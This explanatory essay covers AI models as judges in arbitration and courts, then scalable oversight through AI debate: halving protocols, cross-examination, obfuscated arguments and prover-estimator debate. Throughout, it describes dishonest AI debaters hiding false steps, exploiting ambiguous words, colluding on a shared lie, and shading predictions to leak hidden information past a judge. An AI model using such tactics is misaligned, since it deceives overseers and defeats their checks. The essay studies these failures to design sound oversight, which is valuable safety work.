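Courts elsewhere may be less strict. US federal law lets a court overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation would be enough by itself to overturn an award. The first American case on the question, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, concerned an arbitrator accused of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, but a federal court dismissed it in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a bill that would generally prohibit arbitrators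 from delegating any part of a decision to generative AI, and lists the AAA as an opponent. The legislature passed the bill on 1 September 2026, according to NetForLawyers' *California Passes Law Governing Attorney Use of Generative AI* (2026).

### Testing models as judges

A clerk can catch invented citations by looking them up, but it is harder to find out whether a model judges well. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, this time using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants decided an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case. The researchers varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, while the human judges had done the opposite.

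Suttle reports that Posner and Saran considered GPT-4o a competent judge that applied precedent correctly. People who think the law should be predictable will prefer it to the human judges, but those who think judges should soften rules that produce harsh results may prefer the humans.

Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested whether leading models of the time answered legal questions consistently. They put each of 500 questions from real cases to the models repeatedly, using settings meant to minimize variation in the answers. The models often gave different answers to the same question, so a litigant could win or lose depending on which run counted.

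Neither experiment tested how far a judge's decision depends on who argues the case. A judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing the parties. But if the better advocate wins regardless of the merits, the outcome depends on who can afford the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure how much the choice of advocate matters. It used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides of every case. In each of 24,000 trials, a model acting as judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different models, and picked a winner.

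Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so if the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each would win about half the time whatever the judge thought of the cases. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured persuadability by how far the results departed from 50 percent. They tested 20 judges, counting the same model with more or less reasoning as two, and found all of them persuadable. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, it won from 63 to over 90 percent of the time.

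A low figure can mean that a judge is steady or that it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, usually the weakest and strongest advocates, with the order of the parties reversed. The table shows results for four of the judges. Its win rates come from trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question.

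| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano was the hardest of the four to persuade, but its resistance was mostly noise, because a judge who tossed a coin would have changed about half its verdicts. GPT-5.1 was much steadier, but about one verdict in six still depended on which side it read first, and no legal system would accept that as a reason for a decision.

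A judge isn't always wrong to be swayed by a stronger advocate, because that advocate may have found a legal point the other one missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had also seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The legal content therefore made some difference, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the effect of having a stronger advocate.

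The form of the exchange also affected the models' decisions. In a separate test, each model first decided a case from the facts alone and then saw an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 percent of trials when the argument was part of a fresh question, and in 55 percent when it came as a user's reply to the decision. A court that let the losing party reply to such a model's decision would therefore make a reversal more likely.

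None of these persuadability figures has a human baseline, and Suttle points out that getting one would require experiments on judges. Human judges are supposed to be influenced by good advocacy, and clients pay a great deal for it, so the human figure is surely above 50 percent, but nobody knows whether it is nearer to 55 or 90. The cases were also chosen for being hard, which makes persuasion easier, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show that a court should measure a model's persuadability before relying on it, but not that the model would be worse than the judge it replaced.

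### Why accept a verdict that may be wrong?

Those 15 appeals had no agreed correct answer to compare the models against, because the real judges had split. The losing parties still had to obey the majority, and people generally accept that for reasons that don't depend on the majority being right.

One reason to accept a ruling that may be wrong is that disputes have to end. A builder and a client arguing about a defective roof may both be better off with a slightly wrong answer this month than the right one in ten years. Another reason is consent. When two companies agree to arbitrate before they know who will win, each accepts the risk of losing a case it should have won in exchange for the other accepting it too. Defendants don't consent to being sued, so courts depend more on fair treatment. Each side hears the case against it and has an equal chance to answer.

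Accuracy still matters. A coin toss would end disputes quickly and treat both sides equally, but few people would agree to let one decide who pays for a roof. They want a procedure that responds to the evidence and is right reasonably often. Consent can also be weak. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend its AI arbitrator to consumer and employment disputes. In an employment dispute, the worker may have agreed to arbitration by signing a job contract that the employer would not have changed.

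Legal systems have safeguards because any single verdict may be wrong. An appeal gives the loser a second decision by different people, and lets a higher court correct a mistake before others repeat it. Arbitration gives up most of this for speed. Running the same model again would be a poor substitute for an appeal, because the second run would share any systematic bias of the first.

Written reasons show the loser that the judge considered the arguments, and they give an appeal court something to examine. Writing them can also improve the decision. The Quebec Superior Court quotes an earlier judgment saying that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. A language model can produce reasons instantly, but their value is less clear. Suttle notes that even a model's designers have little idea how it reaches a particular conclusion, however eloquent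 its justification. In the experiments, Suttle and Lillis occasionally saw a model name a winner that its own reasoning seemed to have argued against. A reader can still check whether the stated reasons are good, but can't assume that they produced the verdict.

Accountability means that someone must answer for the decision. A judge can face discipline or removal, and an arbitrator who cites nonexistent cases may not get appointed again, but a model has no career to lose. The AAA deals with this by making the human arbitrator responsible for the award, which works only if the arbitrator has the time and inclination to disagree with the model's draft.

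Many critics of automated justice argue that people have a right to a human decision, because machines can't properly explain theirs. The usual reply is that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks both sides miss something. She makes her case in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, an article named after the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary perfect judge. As Frazier and Cox (2026) summarise the argument in *Scaling Laws*, human judges also struggle to explain their decisions, especially when they are uncertain about what they ought to do, and the demand for a "better" decision assumes that we already know what "better" means.

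Suppose an ambulance enters Hart's park, where vehicles are banned, to reach someone who has collapsed. A judge may have no doubt about the facts or the meaning of "vehicle" and still be unsure whether her duty is to apply the rule as written or to serve its purpose. More information about the ambulance won't help her. Engineers who build an AI judge face the same uncertainty, but whichever approach they train into the model will shape its decisions in every court that uses it. Human judges who are unsure can try different approaches in different courts and change course when one turns out badly.

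## How can a weak judge decide between two stronger debaters?

Human judges are usually about as capable as the lawyers they hear, but people who supervise advanced AI systems may have to judge work they could not have done themselves. The model judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiments tended to side with the stronger advocate, which would be worrying if it held for every kind of dispute. But when two parties disagree about the result of a long calculation, a judge who can check one step can tell who is right, even if both parties are far more capable than the judge.

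### Halving the dispute

Suppose a program runs for a million steps from a starting point that everyone accepts. Alice says it ends with the number 7 in memory, and Bob says 9. The judge has no time to run it, but can do this instead:

1. Ask both for the contents of memory after step 500,000. If they give the same contents, their disagreement starts in the second half. If not, it starts in the first half.
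2. Ask about the middle of that half, which is step 750,000 or step 250,000.
3. Keep going. The disputed stretch shrinks to 250,000 steps, then 125,000, and after about 20 rounds to a single step, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
4. Alice and Bob now agree about memory before that step and disagree about it afterwards. If the step multiplies 81 by 3, and Alice says 243 while Bob says 245, the judge does the multiplication.

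If Alice ran the program correctly, she reports the true contents every time. The last contents that both accept are therefore true, and the judge's multiplication will match the contents she reports next. Bob can choose where to lie, but his account must depart from the true one at some step, and the questions narrow the dispute to a step where it does. A billion steps would take only 30 rounds. If both are lying, the judge still picks a winner, but the winner's answer may be wrong.

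A program's memory can hold billions of numbers, too many for the judge to read. Nehab and Teixeira (2022) describe the usual remedy in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*. The parties send a short fingerprint of the memory, calculated so that nobody can feasibly find two different contents with the same fingerprint. At the last step, one party reveals the few numbers that the step uses, with enough information for the judge to check them against the agreed fingerprint.

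Canetti, Riva and Rothblum turned this into a way to rent computing power from strangers. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a client gives the same job to several servers and referees any disagreement between them. An honest server wins every dispute, so the client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. Their prototype, Quin, worked on ordinary Windows programs. *Verde* (2025) applies the method to training and running neural networks. The referee looks for the first operation on which two providers' results differ.

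Blockchains use this method too. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and calculations on it are expensive because every computer repeats them. Arbitrum, a service built on the Ethereum blockchain, does its calculations elsewhere and posts the results to the blockchain. Other parties have a week to challenge a result, and the blockchain acts as the weak judge. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), Arbitrum's BoLD dispute protocol went live on 12 February 2025, with around $10 billion in assets at stake. An honest party needs at most about 60 moves to win a challenge. The last step is arithmetic, so the verdict is also the correct answer, unlike in the Polymarket dispute, where token holders had to vote on what "suit" meant.

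Attackers with a false claim can still try to win by paying to crowd the honest party's moves out of the record until the deadline passes. They can also make a thousand false claims under different names, forcing the honest party to refute them one after another. Nehab and Teixeira counter the second attack with a tournament in which the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims, so a thousand opponents would take around ten rounds.

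### The debate game

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics and report only the most surprising one, and even an expert reading the finished paper could miss this.

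Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to find such faults. Their game, which they developed at OpenAI, goes like this:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge picks the one that said the most useful true thing.
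4. One system's win is the other's loss, and training adjusts each of them to win more often.

Developers would run these debates during training. The two debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them equally strong. After training, the system could answer questions without a debate, because it would have learned to give answers it could defend.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. She can't win by switching to Hawaii, because that concedes the argument about Alaska. The debate covers only some of the relevant facts, but if both debaters are skilled, each picks the point the other will find hardest to answer, so the one line of argument they follow is evidence about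 all the lines they left out. Similarly, a beginner can learn something about which of two Go champions is better by watching one game and counting the score.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit. Irving and his colleagues tested this informally with a photograph that the debaters could see and the judge couldn't. In their illustration, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that the animal is a dog, so he calls the green patch a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie. Irving and his colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game, but they say the general claim is empirical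 and may fail in other settings.

Whether the debaters state their answers first also matters. In a more formal test, the judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent when the liar could change its answer along the way.

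### Why taking turns helps

To find out how hard a question debate could handle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. What the judge can decide then depends on how many moves the debaters make:

- With no debaters, the judge can answer only the questions it can work out alone. Computer scientists call this class P.
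- With one debater making one move, the judge can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. This class is NP.
- With two moves, Alice makes a claim and Bob tries to refute it. She is right if there is a move she can make such that, for every reply Bob can make, the judge decides for her.
- Every further move adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can decide every question in a class called PSPACE.

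PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that is at most a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. A computer can reuse memory but not time, so this allows very long computations. A machine whose whole state fits in 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible states, and it could pass through nearly all of them before it stops. At a billion steps a second, that would take roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. But if each round of debate halves the number of steps in dispute, about 100 rounds reduce 10³⁰ steps to a single step, which the judge can check. In each round, a debater has to describe only 100 bits.

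Debates of this length can't decide anything beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by going through all possible debates one at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

Counting the primes below a huge number x works similarly, although only Alice makes claims. She states how many primes are below x and how many are below half of x, which also determines how many lie in between. If the total is false, the count for at least one of the two halves must be false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and then test whether that number is prime.

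Theorists understood the power of alternating moves long before anyone proposed using it to supervise AI. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's *Alternation* (1981) studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. At some points it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if every branch does, as in a game where one player looks for a winning move and the other for a refutation. The paper proved that such a machine can decide in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary machine can decide in polynomial space. Later work on competing provers, including Feige and Kilian's in the 1990s, added the weak judge and the two untrusted parties.

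Chandra and his colleagues also proved that, with no limit on time, alternating machines accept exactly the sets whose members an ordinary machine can confirm. So alternation doesn't get around Turing's result that no procedure can always tell whether a program halts. Debate doesn't either. Bob can name the step at which he says a program halts, and halving would then test his claim, but the protocol limits the length of a debate in advance, and some short programs halt only after a number of steps too large to write within that limit. No rule for calculating a longer limit would always leave enough room, because anyone who had such a rule could tell whether any program halts by running it for the largest number of steps that could be written within the limit.

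### Why use two debaters?

A single AI system can also convince a weak judge of any true answer in PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved this in 1992, using a protocol that turns the computation into equations, which the judge tests at random points. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain why the second debater is still needed. Classical protocols like Shamir's require every step to have a mathematical definition. Checking a long legal contract includes steps such as asking a person whether a clause is acceptable, and nobody can write that person's judgment as an equation. Theorists model the person as a human-judgment oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody examines. Debate still works because the judge can put the one disputed question to the oracle.

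Chen and colleagues nevertheless want to avoid debate, because it relies on two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They show that one system is enough if a small share of wrong human judgments wouldn't change the final answer. The judge can then spot-check a sample of the judgments. This condition is reasonable for many tasks, since an answer that one careless reader could overturn isn't very useful. But a single unacceptable clause can make a whole contract unacceptable, and a small sample could easily miss it.

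### How much the judge has to read

The original theorem limits the judge to a polynomial number of steps, which could still mean days of reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge needs to see. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits of the input and debate combined that a judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest side plays perfectly.

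They describe computations as circuits, which are networks of gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose everyone knows how the circuit is wired, it has s gates, and Alice claims that its final output is 0 while Bob claims it is 1. They use a protocol called cross-examination:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
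2. Bob points to one gate by giving its number.
3. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits, which are the gate's two inputs and the output Alice wrote for it.
4. Bob wins if Alice's output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he pointed to the final gate and she wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the answer is 0, Alice can write the correct value at every gate, and Bob has no error to point to. If the answer is 1, she must either write 1 at the final gate, which concedes the debate, or write a wrong value somewhere. The first gate with a wrong value, in order from the inputs, has correct inputs, so its output breaks the gate's rule, and Bob wins by pointing to it.

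For example, suppose two 1s feed an AND gate, whose output goes into an OR gate along with a 0. The final output should be 1. If Alice writes 0 for the AND gate, Bob points to that gate, and the judge sees two 1s producing a 0. If she writes 1 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate, Bob points to the OR gate.

The judge therefore reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, that is at most 23 bits. Halving keeps each message short but takes many rounds, while cross-examination takes a single exchange but requires Alice to write out the whole computation.

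Debaters can also use cross-examination on the judge's own reasoning. At the end of a long debate, the judge may have to do a lot of work to decide who won. Alice can write out that work too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They also show that if PSPACE is widened slightly to allow the judge some fixed advice for each input length, no problem outside the wider class can be decided by reading so few bits.

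A judge can't decide by reading much less than this. A judge who reads ten bits, choosing each after seeing the previous ones, could only ever look in about a thousand places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must therefore read at least about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by only about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That figure is slightly too low, because their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that would do the judge's work. If the circuit's size grows as the cube of the input's length, the bound is 63 bits, which is still very few. But the number of bits is a poor measure of a person's time, because a judge could understand the one step Bob points to in a second if it is an AND gate, or need a week if it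 is a lemma.

### What has to be true for this to work

All these theorems are about perfect play, so they show that the honest side has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. Irving and his colleagues worried that training might go in circles. Both systems might become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. If one started lying again, it would win.

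The debaters also need enormous computing power. To debate the 100-bit machine, they must know its state halfway through 10³⁰ steps, which no real computer could find by running it. Debate between debaters with limited computing power is a separate problem. The two debaters also need roughly equal ability, since a much stronger liar might tell lies that the other can't refute.

The judge and both debaters must agree on the question, including the starting data and the rule for every step. ProPublica and Northpointe largely agreed about the numbers and disagreed about which measure of fairness mattered, so halving their calculations would not have found the source of the dispute. Each step must also have only one correct result. If a simulation includes chance, a dishonest debater can choose random results that look plausible at each step but are almost impossible together, such as a coin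 landing heads a thousand times in a row. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this problem.

Finally, the judge has to be right about the last step. In a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, the debaters might narrow the dispute to one small inference, and the judge might be able to check its logic without knowing what the words mean. But people often accept a bad argument because they like its conclusion. Even a judge who is right about 99.9 percent of steps could get a thousand wrong in a million-step computation, and a liar who knows which steps those are needs only one of them to win the debate.

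Much of the theory of debate rules out mistakes by the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. Its own protocol, which is not a debate, has a person carry out a series of checks. The protocol's guarantee depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries one out wrongly, and both rates have to be measured for each use.

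### Can the debaters learn what convinces the judge?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, criticize the theory for leaving out training. Debate is supposed to teach a model to give good answers, but most theorists had studied a game between debaters who already know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI systems will outdo people mainly through computing power. As far as anyone knows, no physical machine can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE efficiently. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, seems to solve a very hard problem because it has learned which proteins occur in nature. They conclude that the theory should centre on learning.

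In this model, questions arrive one at a time. A debater called the Proposer gives a yes-or-no answer and argues for it, the Responder replies, and the judge gives a verdict on the exchange. The debaters start with a list of possible judges and don't know which one they face. They see the verdicts but never the correct answers, so when a bad argument for a true answer loses, they may not be able to tell why.

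The main theorem concerns debaters who cooperate to learn the truth and don't choose at random. An opponent picks each question and verdict to cause as many wrong answers as possible, but the verdicts must fit at least one judge on the list. The debate learning dimension is the largest number of wrong answers this opponent can force. Lechner and colleagues define it through a tree of all the ways the debates could go, and prove that the best learner gives exactly this many wrong answers in the worst case, however many questions it faces. If the dimension is infinite, no such learner can guarantee a finite number of wrong answers. The theorem makes the question of whether debate can teach something precise, but it doesn't give the dimension for any real judge, and nobody has a list of the ways people might judge.

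One of their examples shows how debaters can fail to learn. A single question is repeated forever, and the Proposer can use one of two arguments. If it uses the good argument, the judge reaches the correct verdict whatever the Responder does. Otherwise, the judge goes along with the Responder. A Proposer that picks at random starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument a quarter of the time. If the Responder always objects, the Proposer loses, tries something else, and soon finds the truth. On average it loses only 1.5 times. But if the Responder always agrees, the Proposer keeps winning with the wrong answer and never changes it.

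A Responder that only wants to limit its worst-case losses has no reason to object, because in the worst case the Proposer always has the good argument and the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided. Even then, in another of their examples, opponents who each play as well as possible by this measure can get half the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

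Each wrong verdict by the judge can cause the learner to make many mistakes. If the dimension is d and the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then on some problems every learner will make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. With a dimension of 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could therefore lead to on the order of a thousand wrong answers. In ordinary learning from corrected examples, k wrong corrections add only a little more than k mistakes.

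Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters when they act honestly, but rejected the idea because developers have no independent measure of honesty. Two systems that share a reward for seeming honest could agree on the same lie. The new theory rules this out by assuming that the cooperating debaters aim to make as few mistakes as possible. A developer can't train for that goal directly, since counting mistakes would require the correct answers that debate is meant to find.

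## Does the honest debater win when it cannot find the flaw?

The original debate theorem assumes that the honest debater can find any flaw in its opponent's argument, however much computation that takes. Real debaters can't, as researchers at OpenAI found when they tested debate with people.

### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe the first trials, from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a tricky physics question debated it before a judge who didn't. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong answer by any means. A typical question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

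At first the debaters wrote freely, and the results were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers then had each debater split an argument into a few short claims. The opponent objected to some of these, and the next round dealt with one objection. The judge ruled only on the last and narrowest dispute.

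Dishonest debaters then took advantage of ambiguous words. One of them argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that water spills over. The debater switched meanings depending on which half of the argument was attacked. To stop this, the researchers let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which wouldn't know which half was under attack. This commits a liar to one version of the story, as writing out a whole computation in advance does. People can't be copied, so human debaters replayed the debate from an earlier point when an answer surprised them.

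None of this helped when the honest debater didn't know where the flaw was. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue for a different answer. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

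### Knowing that an argument is false

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw the opponent can't find with the effort available to them.

For example, suppose someone multiplies two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, and asks whether the product is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, without revealing the factors. Alice claims it is prime anyway. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers from 2 to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

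Nine of her claims are true and one is false. Bob knows this, but the test he used to show that the number isn't prime doesn't show where the factor lies, and nobody knows a fast way to find out with an ordinary computer. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one without a factor, and everything Alice goes on to claim about it will be true. If he picks the right range, she divides it into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again. After three rounds, his chance of having picked the right range every time is one in a thousand.

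If the judge ruled against Alice whenever Bob insisted that there was a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long proof. Whether Bob is honest or not, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps look correct wherever anyone checks, one debater who defends it, and another who says it is flawed.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime number example would fool anyone in practice, because Bob could explain why factors are hard to find and why his own test is easy to verify. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they found that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the final answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. The debater supports each of these two arguments in the same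 way, and keeps going until the false step is hidden among a large number of plausible ones.

An expert may sense that such an argument approaches the problem in an odd way, but that sense often comes from solving many similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if the debaters could find a flaw by searching at random. That is possible if the argument is short enough to search, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false. Theorists have since developed protocols for both cases.

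### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with arguments short enough to check in full. It uses cross-examination, in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one wrong step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs only on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscated arguments don't arise, because Bob can carry out each step himself and see where Alice's version differs.

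Some of the steps can be human judgments. For example, to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice has to find the studies, leave out any with clear flaws, and combine the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment, so she predicts what share of people would call each study flawed. Suppose she predicts 75 percent for one study and leaves it out. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75 percent.

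The size of the sample depends on how much small errors in these predictions affect the final answer. Suppose errors of up to one percentage point in every prediction change the probability of the final answer by at most K points. The sample then grows with the square of K but doesn't otherwise depend on the length of the computation. As written, the protocol would need millions of answers even when K is 1, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce that. For some computations, K is as large as the number of steps, and then the method saves nothing.

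*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that allowing small errors also lets Alice shade each prediction slightly and still win. Over many rounds, these shifts can convey a growing amount of information about something the judge never asked about, even though the verdict is correct.

A bigger limitation is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. An AI system may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned in training. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the version that people could check might be as long as the system's entire training data. Even if writing it out only squared the number of steps, a million steps would become a trillion. Alice could instead write out the short version and expand only the step that Bob disputes. But Bob may not know which step is false, so obfuscated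 arguments would be a problem again.

The same post discusses letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. In the prime number example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor. Because he knows the answer, he can catch her if she only pretends to know it. This works only if Bob can invent problems that look exactly like the real ones but whose answers he knows. For some problems based on cryptographic functions, that is as hard as solving the problem itself.

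### Why the proofs include an oracle

These protocols all represent people's answers with the human-judgment oracle. The proofs must hold whatever those answers are, which rules out some of the most powerful methods in the theory of computation.

Shamir's protocol for a single AI system is one of them. It writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and turns "A and B" into A × B. The judge then tests the equations at other numbers, such as A = 7 and B = 12, because a false equation that holds for 0 and 1 will almost certainly fail at a random number. This works for multiplication, since 7 × 12 has an answer, but it doesn't work if a step is to ask a lawyer whether a clause is acceptable. A computer stores the clause as a string of 0s and 1s, and if one of them is replaced with a 7, the string no longer represents a clause that the lawyer could assess.

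Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Shamir's theorem is actually false once the computation can consult an oracle of this kind, whereas debate still works.

The oracle is still a generous model of human judgment. It assumes that the debaters can predict people's answers, and it counts those answers as correct. But Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) acknowledges that systematic human error is a weak point of debate.

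### Betting on the opponent's doubts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim and for each combination of them.
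3. Alice picks a claim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They split that claim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge the last one directly.

At each stage, Alice's score depends on the gap between Bob's probability for a claim and what his probabilities for its parts imply. At the end, it depends on the gap between Bob's probability and the person's judgment. She gains the size of the gap if she bet in the right direction and loses the same amount if she didn't.

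In the prime number example, Bob says that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. Suppose she bets that 90 percent is too low for one of the ranges, and whether that range contains the factor is then revealed. Nine times in ten it doesn't and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it does and she loses 0.9. She gains nothing on average, and the same is true if she bets that 90 percent is too high. If neither debater can find the flaw, Alice's false argument therefore gains her nothing on average, whereas it would have won under the older rules.

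Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average winnings low with computing power loosely comparable to hers. Their bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is about a billion when q is 10, so Alice can split her argument into only a few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that such a Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him in some other way.

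An honest debater, Alice, can still lose to a dishonest one, Bob. Suppose her conclusion depends on a thousand claims, all true. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Each of his estimates is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by showing that any one of them is wrong. Yet together they imply that her conclusion is false.

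The theorem therefore protects Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the claims can change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. She must also know the correct answer to every claim she might have to defend. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem that three of the authors later found and fixed.

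If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, find this tolerable because returning no answer rather than a false one makes debate less useful but not less safe. That is true if developers are willing to go without an answer, but a developer who badly needs one might use the model's answer without the check.

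### Searching at random

Li and colleagues later designed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Suppose there are 99 papers on a scientific question, and everyone agrees to accept a claim if a majority of the papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, meet that standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a slightly better than 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie, even if he doesn't know where the lies are.

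Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If she is lying about even one of them, there is no majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the lie. The protocol disallows this argument, and Alice loses if she makes it.

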